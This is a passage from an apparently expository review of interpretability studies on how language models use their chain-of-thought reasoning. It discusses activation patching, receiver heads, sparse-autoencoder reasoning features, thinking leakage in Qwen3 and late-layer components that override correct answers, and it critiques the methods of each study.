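The researchers plotted the attention of one such head per model on three problems each. In most of the nine plots, the head attended to the beginning of the reasoning when the answer began, then moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed. The path often stopped near "wait" or "alternatively", which tend to introduce a check or a second attempt. Several plots show parallel paths, apparently one for each attempt at the problem. The head follows the original solution as the model restates it in order, which resembles targeted retrieval in the counting experiments, where a head moved from record to record as the model listed them.

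Attention maps can also suggest explanations that don't hold up. In one trace, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify an expression to the form Ar² + Br + C, and it wrote that C is 0 when the correct value was −24. The model must have lost the constant earlier, because it had already written the simplified expression without the −24, and "C is 0" correctly describes that faulty expression. In the sentence after the faulty expression, the model had remarked that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". A head in layer 16 attended strongly to this remark when the model wrote "C is 0", and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant. They only looked at the head's attention and didn't intervene on the head, which could have tested their explanation.

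### Changing one token in the reasoning

They did intervene in a simpler task. One question was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", and its counterpart asked about a hexagon. An OpenAI model helped produce dozens of such pairs. Because the two reasoning traces in each pair differed in length and wording, the researchers padded them to the same length and ended both with a standard phrase stating the answer.

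They then copied the residual stream at one token of this phrase from the pentagon run into the hexagon run, one layer at a time. In the example they show in detail, patching the number in the reasoning gave a recovery score of up to about 0.5. If the margins between the two answers are equal and opposite in the two runs, say +4 and −4, a score of 0.5 brings the margin to 0, so the answers are tied.

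Zhang and colleagues describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer. The result is strong evidence that the answer depends on that token, but a score of 0.5 is only about halfway to a full flip. One would expect a partial effect, since the question and the rest of the reasoning still pointed to 6.

The patch worked in the earlier layers and lost its effect in later ones. Patching the last token before the answer began to work at about the depth where the first patch lost its effect. The answer position therefore copies the number in the middle layers, at roughly the same depth as the heads that attend strongly to the reasoning. The researchers didn't ablate those heads, so the match in depth only suggests that they do the copying.

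This experiment is better evidence about the effect of the written words than about hidden activity. Patching a token in a very early layer is almost the same as replacing the written 6 with a 5, so the results could come entirely from the identity of the written number. The task is also the easiest possible case of reading, because the reasoning has already stated the answer and the model only has to copy it. The effect was larger when the phrase contained the same "boxed" tag that came just before the final answer. Induction heads may have found the first tag and copied the number after it.

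### Copying one hidden state into a direct run

If the cache contains more of a solution than the text does, a single vector from the reasoning might help a model that has no reasoning text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested this on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school-level word problems. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B first solved each problem step by step, while the researchers saved the residual stream at every reasoning token.

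They then gave the same model the same question with the instruction "Answer only with the final numeric result. Do not show steps." At the last token of this prompt, they replaced the vector in one layer with the vector saved from the same layer at a reasoning token, and let the model continue freely. They repeated this for every reasoning token, in every second layer and the last one. For a trace of 150 tokens, this gives about 2,400 attempts in Llama, which has 32 layers.

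Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly under the direct prompt and 84.6% with written steps. For Qwen, the figures were 19.8% and 89.2%. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. These include nearly all the problems on which the original reasoning had failed (all but six in Llama).

Since a search this large can succeed by chance, the share of patches that succeed is more informative. For the problems that Llama's reasoning got wrong, the median share was 8.1%. A randomly chosen problem with correct reasoning had a higher share than a randomly chosen one with incorrect reasoning 82% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that correct traces contain more information about the solution. It could also mean that those problems were easier, so any second attempt was more likely to succeed.

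Success also varied by layer, token type and position:

| Source of the vector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results, such as the 13 in 16 − 3 = 13 | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Operands, such as the 16 and the 3 | 13.2% | 11.5% |
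| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |

Vectors from verbs at the beginning of a trace worked well, while vectors from the last quarter and from result tokens worked relatively badly. This is surprising if a successful vector contains the solution, because most of the calculation is complete by the last quarter and the intermediate results appear at the result tokens.

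### Supplying a solution or restarting one

The explanation may be that the patched model can still write steps. The prompt told it not to, but the limit was 400 tokens, and a patch often made it ignore the instruction. For Llama, the researchers sorted the outputs by type:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Share, vectors from first quarter | Share, vectors from last quarter | Correct overall |
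|---|---|---|---|
| Full written steps | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| The answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was correct 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 8.7% without a patch. Most of the benefit came from outputs where the model worked through the problem again. The remaining outputs were empty, meaningless or lacked an answer. Verb patches led the model to write out full steps 30.4% of the time, while number patches usually led it to give only an answer.

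A patch in the last layer can affect only the choice of the first output token, because no later layer processes the new vector or stores it in the cache. Yet this was Qwen's most successful layer, with 35.3% of patches producing the right answer. The patch supplied only that one token, perhaps a word that began a sentence, but this could be enough for the model to then solve the problem from the question as usual.

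Some of the successes from failed traces support the same conclusion. One problem asks how many jellyfish five springs create in four hours if each creates one per second. The original reasoning wrongly gave 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000 and ended with 720,000. After a patch from the token "jelly" in layer 1, the model wrote 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000, the correct answer. After one layer, the vector for "jelly" contains little beyond the word itself and whatever a single round of attention has added, so it is unlikely to have contained the solution.

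A further test limited how much the model could write. With a generous limit, patching the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the trace solved 80% of the problems, while no single combination in the other three quarters solved more than 24%. The 80% is close to the 84.6% Llama achieves when the prompt asks for steps, as one would expect if the patch mainly switches the model into step-by-step writing.

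Fewer than 25 tokens left little room for new reasoning. Vectors from the last quarter now did best, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Bare answers were correct more often when the vector came from the last quarter than from the first (15.3% versus 9.1%). This is better evidence that a hidden state can transfer a result, but the effect is small.

The researchers checked that the vector's content matters by taking about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and rotating each vector towards a random direction without changing its length. When the cosine similarity to the original vector was 0.5, 67.0% of the patches still succeeded, and 20.7% succeeded when the direction was completely random. A random vector contains no solution, so the successes with random directions must come from disturbing the direct answer and leaving the model to solve the problem again.

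The other successes needed something specific to the original vector, but that could just as easily be a cue to write the next sentence about the ducks as an intermediate result. Testing vectors from the reasoning on a different question would help distinguish the two, but the study doesn't report any such test. It also doesn't compare patching with ordinary sampling. A model given thousands of attempts at a problem it failed once will often find the right answer without any patch.

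A vector from a failed trace can lead the model to a correct solution, but this doesn't mean the vector already contained the solution.

### Copying attention-head outputs

The patching experiment by Dura and colleagues on Qwen2.5-0.5B uses short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset and includes reasoning from other questions. It measures only the prediction of the answer's first token, so the model cannot write out a new attempt at the problem before answering.

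The researchers patched the three strongest heads for each part of speech into the direct run all at once. If a head did well for several parts of speech, they used only its output for the one where it worked best.

Their main measure compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens in two runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P, Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

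It is 0 when the distributions are identical, but it depends on which of them comes first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes this asymmetry by comparing both with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

It ranges from 0 to log 2 (about 0.693). P comes from the patched direct run and Q from the run with written steps.

| Activity copied into the direct run | Average JSD from the reasoning run | Average share of the logit margin recovered |
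|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0 |
| Reasoning on the same question | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Reasoning on another question | 0.259 | 9.6% |

Random values raised the divergence slightly, to 0.402, even though the researchers chose the heads for which random values worked best. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from disturbing the network or picking favourable heads.

However, reasoning on another question reduced the divergence 88% as much as reasoning on the same question, so most of the change in the distribution must be general. The margin in favour of the correct token is more specific to the answer, and reasoning on the other question raised it only 54% as much. The difference in margin between the two sources is probably the best estimate of what the heads carry about the particular problem, and it is about 8% of the margin that written steps add.

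The results also varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. The patch recovered 93% of the margin in one case and moved it 31% in the wrong direction in another. For patches from the same question, the researchers selected the heads using the same problem they tested them on, so those scores may be too high.

The selections based on real reasoning used 89 to 99 of the model's 336 heads across all problems, and 70–76% of the choices fell in the middle layers. Layer 14 of 24 appeared most often. The selections based on random values were spread over 175 to 186 heads.

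Removing these heads also lowered accuracy when there was no written reasoning to read, so they do more than read written steps and appear to contribute to arithmetic in general. On bare equations such as 14 + 312, the model solved 11 of the 32 problems both normally and with random heads removed, but only 3 with the selected heads removed. When the model answered the word problems directly, removing the selected heads reduced the number solved from 10 to 4, though removing random heads reduced it to 5.

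### What a tiny model can show

A model with half a billion parameters is small enough to search exhaustively. Testing each of the 336 heads at each token of a 50-token trace takes 16,800 patched runs, or about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. In a much larger model, researchers would have to guess in advance which heads and tokens to test. The result shows that, in at least one case, head outputs from a reasoning run can push a direct run towards the right answer.

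It is less useful as a guide to how larger models read their reasoning. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved only 21 of the 32 problems with written steps and failed on most of the bare equations, so many of its errors must come from difficulty with arithmetic that a larger model would handle easily. Qwen models also split numbers into digits, so the measured prediction covers at most the first digit of the answer.

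The design has a limitation that would remain in a larger model. In an ordinary run, attention heads at the answer position read from earlier reasoning tokens, but the patch inserts the outputs of heads at the reasoning tokens into the answer position. Like other many-to-one patches, it tests only sufficiency.

### Sentences that steer the rest of the trace

Much of the reasoning in a long trace affects the answer only through the text that follows it. *Thought Anchors* examines this in another distilled R1 model, with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. It uses one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 traces average 144 sentences.

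As described earlier, they scored sentences by forcing an immediate answer and by resampling the rest of the trace. They forced 100 answers after each sentence, and for resampling they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. The importance of a sentence under resampling is

importance = D(answers without the sentence, answers with it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence given above. Suppose that 30% of the continuations reach the right answer without the sentence and 70% reach one particular wrong answer, while with the sentence the split is 80% to 20%. The importance is 0.3 · log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The researchers counted only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning, because a paraphrase would make an important sentence look dispensable.

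Sentences containing calculations changed the answer most when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, but plans and expressions of doubt had more influence when the model could continue reasoning. This makes sense if the answer position mainly reads results, because a plan contains no result but determines which results the model writes later.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, giving 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately after it didn't reveal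 the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet calculated anything from the new plan.

The researchers also looked for direct connections between sentences. They blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. In the same trace, blocking the sentence that proposed rechecking the answer of 20 strongly affected the sentence that pointed out the conflict with 19. It also affected the sentence that explained the mistake, 54 sentences after the blocked one.

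Blocking and resampling scores agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement was expected, since resampling includes indirect effects as well as the direct ones that blocking measures. Some may also be an artefact, because blocking a whole sentence puts the network in an unusual state.

### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

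Certain attention heads concentrate on a small number of earlier sentences, and *Thought Anchors* calls them receiver heads. To find them, the researchers measured how much attention each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. For each head, they then calculated the kurtosis of these values x:

kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

The kurtosis is about 98 if one sentence in a hundred receives all the attention, and 1 if half the sentences share all of it equally.

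The same heads tend to act as receiver heads across different problems. The heads' scores on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 highest-scoring heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though randomly chosen heads already reached 0.45. These sentences were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks, while calculations received little attention.

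Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have more effect on later sentences in the resampling tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives, which makes the relationship harder to interpret. These heads are therefore more useful for finding sentences to test than for measuring how much a sentence matters.

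Ablating receiver heads lowered accuracy more than ablating randomly chosen heads, so they contribute to solving the problems. But final accuracy doesn't show when they contribute. They could help the model use its conclusions when it answers, or help it return to its plan while it is still reasoning. They attend more to plans than to calculations, which makes the second seem more likely. Receiver heads also appeared to concentrate their attention more in the distilled model than in the ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which suggests that training on reasoning traces increases this concentration.

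## Which features, neurons and heads change when a model reasons

Receiver heads seem to work differently in a model trained to reason. Researchers have also searched more broadly for such differences by comparing a network's activity with and without reasoning. Because the text differs too, a neuron that is more active during reasoning may only be responding to words like "therefore". The comparison also misses any feature that matters equally in both modes, because its activity doesn't change.

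### Sparse autoencoders and two small models

The residual stream holds many pieces of information as overlapping directions, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector x as a weighted sum

x ≈ f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + fₘ · dₘ

where the directions d come from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ · (|f₁| + … + |fₘ|), which pushes most of the weights f to zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer its meaning from the texts where its weight is highest.

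Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used this method to compare two prompts for GSM8K word problems, the bare question and the question preceded by three examples solved step by step. They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token, in layer 2 of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They then replaced some features in the bare-question run with those from the run with examples and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

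In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the two features that differed most raised the answer's log-probability by up to 3.2, which is about a 25-fold increase in probability. In Pythia-70M, the replacements did not reliably raise the log-probability and often lowered it. Chen and colleagues first called this a scale threshold, but two models can establish only a contrast between two scales, which is how they describe it in the published abstract.

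In the larger model, features drawn at random often helped more than the ones that differed most. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. The result could also mean that the choice of features hardly matters, because the swap mostly transfers the format of the prompt. At the last prompt token, the model hasn't written any reasoning yet, and after two layers the vector there may contain little more than a sign that an answer comes next. The random features also came from the same reasoning prompt, so the comparison doesn't test whether features from an unrelated problem would work just as well.

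Another technical problem is that the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt format, so feature 50 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 50 in the other. They describe no step for matching features between the two dictionaries.

Pythia models of this size solve hardly any GSM8K problems, with or without worked examples, and the study reports no accuracy. It measures only the correct answer's log-probability, so a patch that made every number more likely would count as a success. The result suggests that worked examples leave something transferable in the larger model's early layers. Because these models can rarely solve the problems, the result is little evidence of how a model solves one in steps.

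Worked examples also made the residual stream sparser (more of its values were close to zero), especially in the larger model. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of more modular computation. They also had GPT-3.5 describe the features and tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity. In Pythia-2.8B, the average score was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so low that the descriptions predicted almost nothing.

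### Counting active neurons

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, counted active MLP neurons in six Llama and Gemma models on nine datasets, comparing reasoning prompts with standard prompts. They treated a neuron as active if its output was above zero, and averaged the count over all the tokens a model generated.

Reasoning prompts generally lowered the total number of active neurons. On AQuA, a multiple-choice arithmetic test, Llama 3.1 70B went from about 820,000 active neurons per token to about 790,000. The direction of the change depended on the task only in the last third of the layers, where the differences were largest. In those layers, activity fell in open-domain tasks such as GSM8K, where the answer can be any number or phrase, and rose in closed-domain tasks such as coin flips, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. AQuA is closed-domain,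 so its count rose in the later layers even though its total fell.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning narrows the search when many answers are possible, but makes the model consider every option when there are only a few. A simpler explanation is that the average neuron counts with and without reasoning cover different kinds of token. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question is little more than a letter, while a reasoned answer adds dozens of words and numbers. GSM8K and AQuA both contain arithmetic problems and differ mainly in the form of the answer, so the contrast between them fits both explanations. Counting neurons only at the token where the model gives its answer would help distinguish between them.

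The interpretation of this kind of analysis has already changed once. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) reported in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* that reasoning activated a broader set of neurons in the final layers, and took this as a sign that the model was retrieving more knowledge.

The rise in activity on closed-domain tasks is compatible with the sparsity result from Pythia. Chen and colleagues tested only GSM8K, where Yang and colleagues also found less activity. The measurements also differ. Chen and colleagues counted near-zero entries in the residual stream as the model read a prompt, while Yang and colleagues counted positive MLP neurons as it wrote. A vector can have few large entries even if many neurons contributed to it. Neither study varied the amount of activity to test its effect on accuracy, so neither shows that sparser activity helps a model reason.

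### Starting to reason with one feature

Some experiments separate the internal state that leads a model to reason from the reasoning text itself. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activation at the first generated token changed when the prompt asked for steps. They boosted each candidate separately on training questions and kept the ones that improved the answers. In the main test, they gave the model a direct prompt, boosted one feature at the first generated token only, and let the model continue normally.

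The results on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets, include these:

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, one feature boosted | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

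The boosted models improved by writing out steps, so the feature starts written reasoning but doesn't replace it. Similarly, the earlier patches from reasoning traces mostly helped by making the model solve the problem again. When boosted, Llama-3.3-70B needed about a fifth as many tokens as with the step-by-step prompt, so much of the text it usually writes may be unnecessary on problems this easy.

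On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, neither boosting nor step-by-step prompts helped consistently. But Qwen3-4B's step-by-step outputs averaged 510 tokens with very little variation and scored 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A length limit probably cut many of them off before the answer.

To check that the feature wasn't just responding to wording, He and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" without calculating. The feature was less active than under a direct prompt. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly, although they never mentioned steps. Its activity peaked early and then dropped, which is consistent with it helping to start a solution rather than carry it out.

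The reverse experiment suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while the model reasoned step by step. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. The average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens, so long text isn't enough for a correct answer. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect general damage to the network, since the suppression acted on every token.

### Features that respond to words

Features found by comparing texts with and without reasoning can often be activated by particular words, even when the text contains no reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning activated 45–90% of the features, depending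 on the combination.

A language model searched for counterexamples for the remaining features. It wrote non-reasoning texts that activated these features, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that no longer activated them. No feature passed all the tests.

The penalty in a sparse autoencoder may cause part of this problem. When the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/2. Suppose a word like "wait" contributes a weight of 1, and the rest of the reasoning contributes about 0.1 in each of 100 directions. With λ = 0.6, the word keeps a weight of 0.7 and nearly everything else disappears, even though the two parts had the same overall size. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this for an idealised autoencoder.

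Their results don't refute the boosting experiment, because He and colleagues chose features by their effect on answers. A feature can start a chain of thought without representing the reasoning in it, possibly just by making the model more likely to write a word that usually opens a worked solution. The candidates also varied by task. The top 25 from GSM8K and the top 25 from a logical deduction task had only about four in common, so "reasoning feature" is too strong a name for most of them.

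### Thinking leakage

Qwen3's thinking switch changes the model's state through a difference of only four tokens in the prompt. In non-thinking mode, the program adds an empty reasoning block to the end of the prompt, consisting of an opening marker, a blank line, a closing marker and another blank line.

Two studies from 2026 found that further training in non-thinking mode partly brings back the thinking state, an effect both call thinking leakage. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with the empty block in place, rewarding only correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% in thinking mode. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many expressions like "wait" and "let me check". The model therefore did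 not answer directly either before or after training.

To separate the internal state from the text, Zhu and colleagues had the models read identical recorded responses. Let v be the average change in the middle layer's residual stream when the original model reads them after the thinking prompt instead of the non-thinking one. Let δ be the change that training causes under the non-thinking prompt. The shift towards thinking is

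α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

A shift of 0 means training doesn't move the state along v, and a shift of 1 means training moves the state as far along v as the thinking prompt does. The shift was 0.56 for the 8B model, 0.40 for the 4B model and 0.21 for the 1.7B model. Since the response text was the same in every case, these shifts can't come from extra reasoning tokens. Training also moved the 8B model's state by a similar amount in directions unrelated to v.

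Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the accuracy gain depends on this state. While the trained 8B model wrote its answers, they kept resetting eight directions per layer, chosen to capture the difference between the modes, to the original model's values on the same tokens. This removed 75% of the gain, compared with 22% for eight directions of large general variation and none for random ones. Copying the trained model's values into the original transferred half of the gain. Response length also changed, so the state probably affects accuracy largely by changing how much reasoning the model writes.

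### The heads that read the empty block

Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in the original Qwen3-8B and measured α along with the model's predictions:

| Heads that could no longer read the block | Shift α | Difference from thinking-mode predictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 89% |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% |
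| A random 5% | 0.03 | 3% |

Training appears to act through some of the same heads. Copying the output of a single head, head 19 in layer 18, from the trained 8B model into the original produced 44% of the shift along v. The head in the same place produced 37% in the 4B model, and a different head produced 54% in the 1.7B model. These figures held on responses that weren't used to find the heads.

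The single-head effects overlap and interact, so in the 8B model they add up to 250% and can't be read as shares of a total. The experiment also measured only movement along v, so it doesn't show that one head accounts for 44% of the accuracy gain.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used a different method to identify the heads active in models with a thinking switch. They found no heads exclusive to thinking mode, while non-thinking mode used a broader set that seemed to compensate for the missing reasoning. That fits the idea that the empty block suppresses computation the model can already do. Their ablations are noisy, though. In one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without such a switch, removing heads identified as important for reasoning raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems.

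The thinking prompt has little effect on most individual predictions. On identical text, the divergence between the two modes was 17–20 at the first response token, but only 0.02–0.03 per token afterward. The choice of opening may therefore matter most, which would help explain why He and colleagues needed to intervene only once. Small differences can add up over thousands of tokens, however.

### How much of the gain is leakage

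In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) extended the test to three training methods and a second model family, MiniCPM. They used a single direction, the average difference between a model's residual streams in thinking and non-thinking modes. Adding this direction to an untrained model's activations in non-thinking mode reproduced 92–110% of the best trained version's accuracy gain.

They also subtracted from each trained model the amount it had moved along this direction, and calculated

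leakage ratio = (trained − subtracted) / (trained − original)

where each term is an accuracy. If training raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and subtraction lowers it to 28%, the ratio is 12/20, or 60%. Across the nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards thinking, it ranged from 42% to 79%. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect. In two versions that had become worse and moved away from thinking, reversing the movement raised accuracy, so the intervention doesn't simply damage the model.

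When Zhu and colleagues reset v alone, they removed only 22% of the gain, no more than with their control directions. The results probably differ because Liu and Honavar took their direction from text that each mode had written itself, so the direction also includes differences in wording. They also caution that the gain remaining after subtraction isn't necessarily a new skill, since one direction may not capture all the leakage.

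### Instructions that thinking mode helps or hurts

Long reasoning helps models with mathematics, but thinking mode can make them break simple instructions. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Thinking mode lowered the share of prompts answered correctly by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10–20% of the prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other.

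Performance improved by 5.3 points on "planning" instructions, such as writing a certain number of words, and fell by 8.5 points on "precision" instructions, such as using no commas. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the difference between them in those results is partly a product of how they were chosen. All four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, which is stronger evidence because their results weren't used to form the groups. Much of the drop on precision instructions accompanied changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the drop was only about 2 points.

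To test whether the difference was already present before the model wrote anything, Senthil Kumar took each instruction that passed in only one mode, copied one layer's attention or MLP output from the passing mode's prompt into the failing mode's prompt, and generated a new response. For 52% of the 156 precision failures, at least one such patch made the instruction pass, compared with only 31% of the 59 planning failures. Senthil Kumar suggests that the benefits for planning depend more on the written trace, while information relevant to precision is easier to recover from the prompt.

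This interpretation has a serious problem if the study used the standard Qwen3 prompts. In those, the non-thinking prompt is the thinking prompt with the empty block added at the end. Later tokens can't affect earlier vectors, so the vectors should be identical at every position the two prompts share. The patches covered only those positions, so they should have changed nothing.

The results look consistent with that. Attention and MLP patches worked almost equally often, the gap between the two groups hardly varied with depth, and when any patch restored an instruction, more than three quarters of the others did too. Tiny numerical differences between runs could have changed the responses instead. The precision failures occurred in thinking mode, where such differences have more chances to alter the answer because the trace is long.

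## Whether reasoning bypasses the parts that cause wrong direct answers

Many direct answers are wrong because the network lacks information it needs, such as a fact that it retrieves too late to use. Others seem to be wrong because a component in a later layer pushes the output towards a wrong answer after the network has worked out the right one. When written steps correct this second kind of error, they must either overcome the push or avoid it. To find out which, researchers first have to locate the component, and they have tried to do so for a few simple errors.

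### Ten apples counted as eight

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* describes five small models that were asked to count how often a word appears in a list and reply with only the number. When the list was the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

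In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from the last token's residual stream at every layer after the embedding. But the probe's 13 training prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, and each extra word made the prompt one token longer. The probe may therefore have detected prompt length rather than a count that the model could use in its answer.

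The logit lens evidence is mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-scoring number was 12 both entering layer 14 of 16 and after that layer's attention step, and the MLP then changed it to 8. The same change happened at every length tested from 8 to 15 apples, so the MLP mostly replaced one wrong number with another. Llama-3.2-3B better fits the idea that a correct answer is overwritten. With ten apples, the top-scoring number entering layer 26 of 28 was the correct 10, and the MLP changed it to 14.

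The causal test was to ablate these two MLPs, either by setting the output to zero or, in the 3B model, by replacing it with an average over lists of different words. The models then gave these counts:

| Apples in the list | 1B model, intact | 1B model, layer 14 MLP zeroed | 3B model, layer 26 MLP zeroed | 3B model, layer 26 MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
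| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the MLP changed some answers but never corrected one, and it turned the count of eight from right to wrong. The MLP therefore affects the answer, but removing it doesn't reveal a correct count.

The 3B results are more encouraging. With the averaged output, the model counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly and was one too high for 10 and 12. Zeroing also moved the logits towards the right number at every length, though the model still answered 14 for ten apples. An MLP in layer 22 also writes 14, which may be why removing only one of the two components isn't enough. These experiments used one prompt per condition, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

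### Letters in a word, and 9.11 against 9.8

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports a similar pattern for questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always output 1.

The probe evidence is better here because the researchers tested their probes on words that had not appeared in training. In most layers, the probes read the letter count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the position where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information had been lost by then.

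The evidence for suppression is less convincing. For about 100 wrong answers per model, the researchers used the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and the probability of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. But the gap has to end up positive in any set of wrong answers, so some widening near the output may only mean that probability concentrates on one number there.

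They tested causality by patching activations between prompts with different counts. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching in one late attention head's activity from the clean run lowered the recovery score by 10–15%, as expected of a head that works against the right answer. But they kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt, so this test doesn't cover the failures. They also didn't remove the suspected components to see whether the right answer came back.

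When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly chose 9.11 if the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, but chose 9.8 if the layout was plainer. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) corrected the wrong answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing run. Copying in the other direction made the model switch to 9.11. Copying the output of the whole layer, its MLP, or the attention in neighbouring layers didn't correct the answer.

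Under the logit lens, the two runs looked similar until layer 25, where the successful run began to favour "9". Patching whole layers around that depth only produced gibberish. An error can therefore become visible far from where an intervention corrects it.

This result is hard to generalise. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials per condition, but they all repeat one prompt with the model always picking its most probable token, so they add little to a single trial. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the patch corrected one of those two, although the text describes success on 80% of the pairs. The main text also contradicts the appendix about which layout fails.

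Sandoval also reports that patching any eight of layer 10's even-numbered heads is enough to fix the error, and that patching odd-numbered heads never fixes it. This would be surprising, since the numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary. The repair doesn't show that layer 10 contains the component that causes the error, because a patch from a successful run brings in the right information.

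The layer 26 MLP in Llama-3.2-3B is the best candidate for a harmful component among these cases, because the model comes closer to the right count without it. None of the three studies tested whether written reasoning changes what the suspected components do.

### Silenced, outweighed or bypassed

Suppose a component pushes the model towards 14 when the right answer is 10. To a first approximation, the margin in favour of the right answer is a sum:

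margin = h + r

where h is the effect of the harmful component and r is the effect of everything else. With invented numbers, h is −3 and r is +1 in the direct run, so the margin is −2 and the model answers 14.

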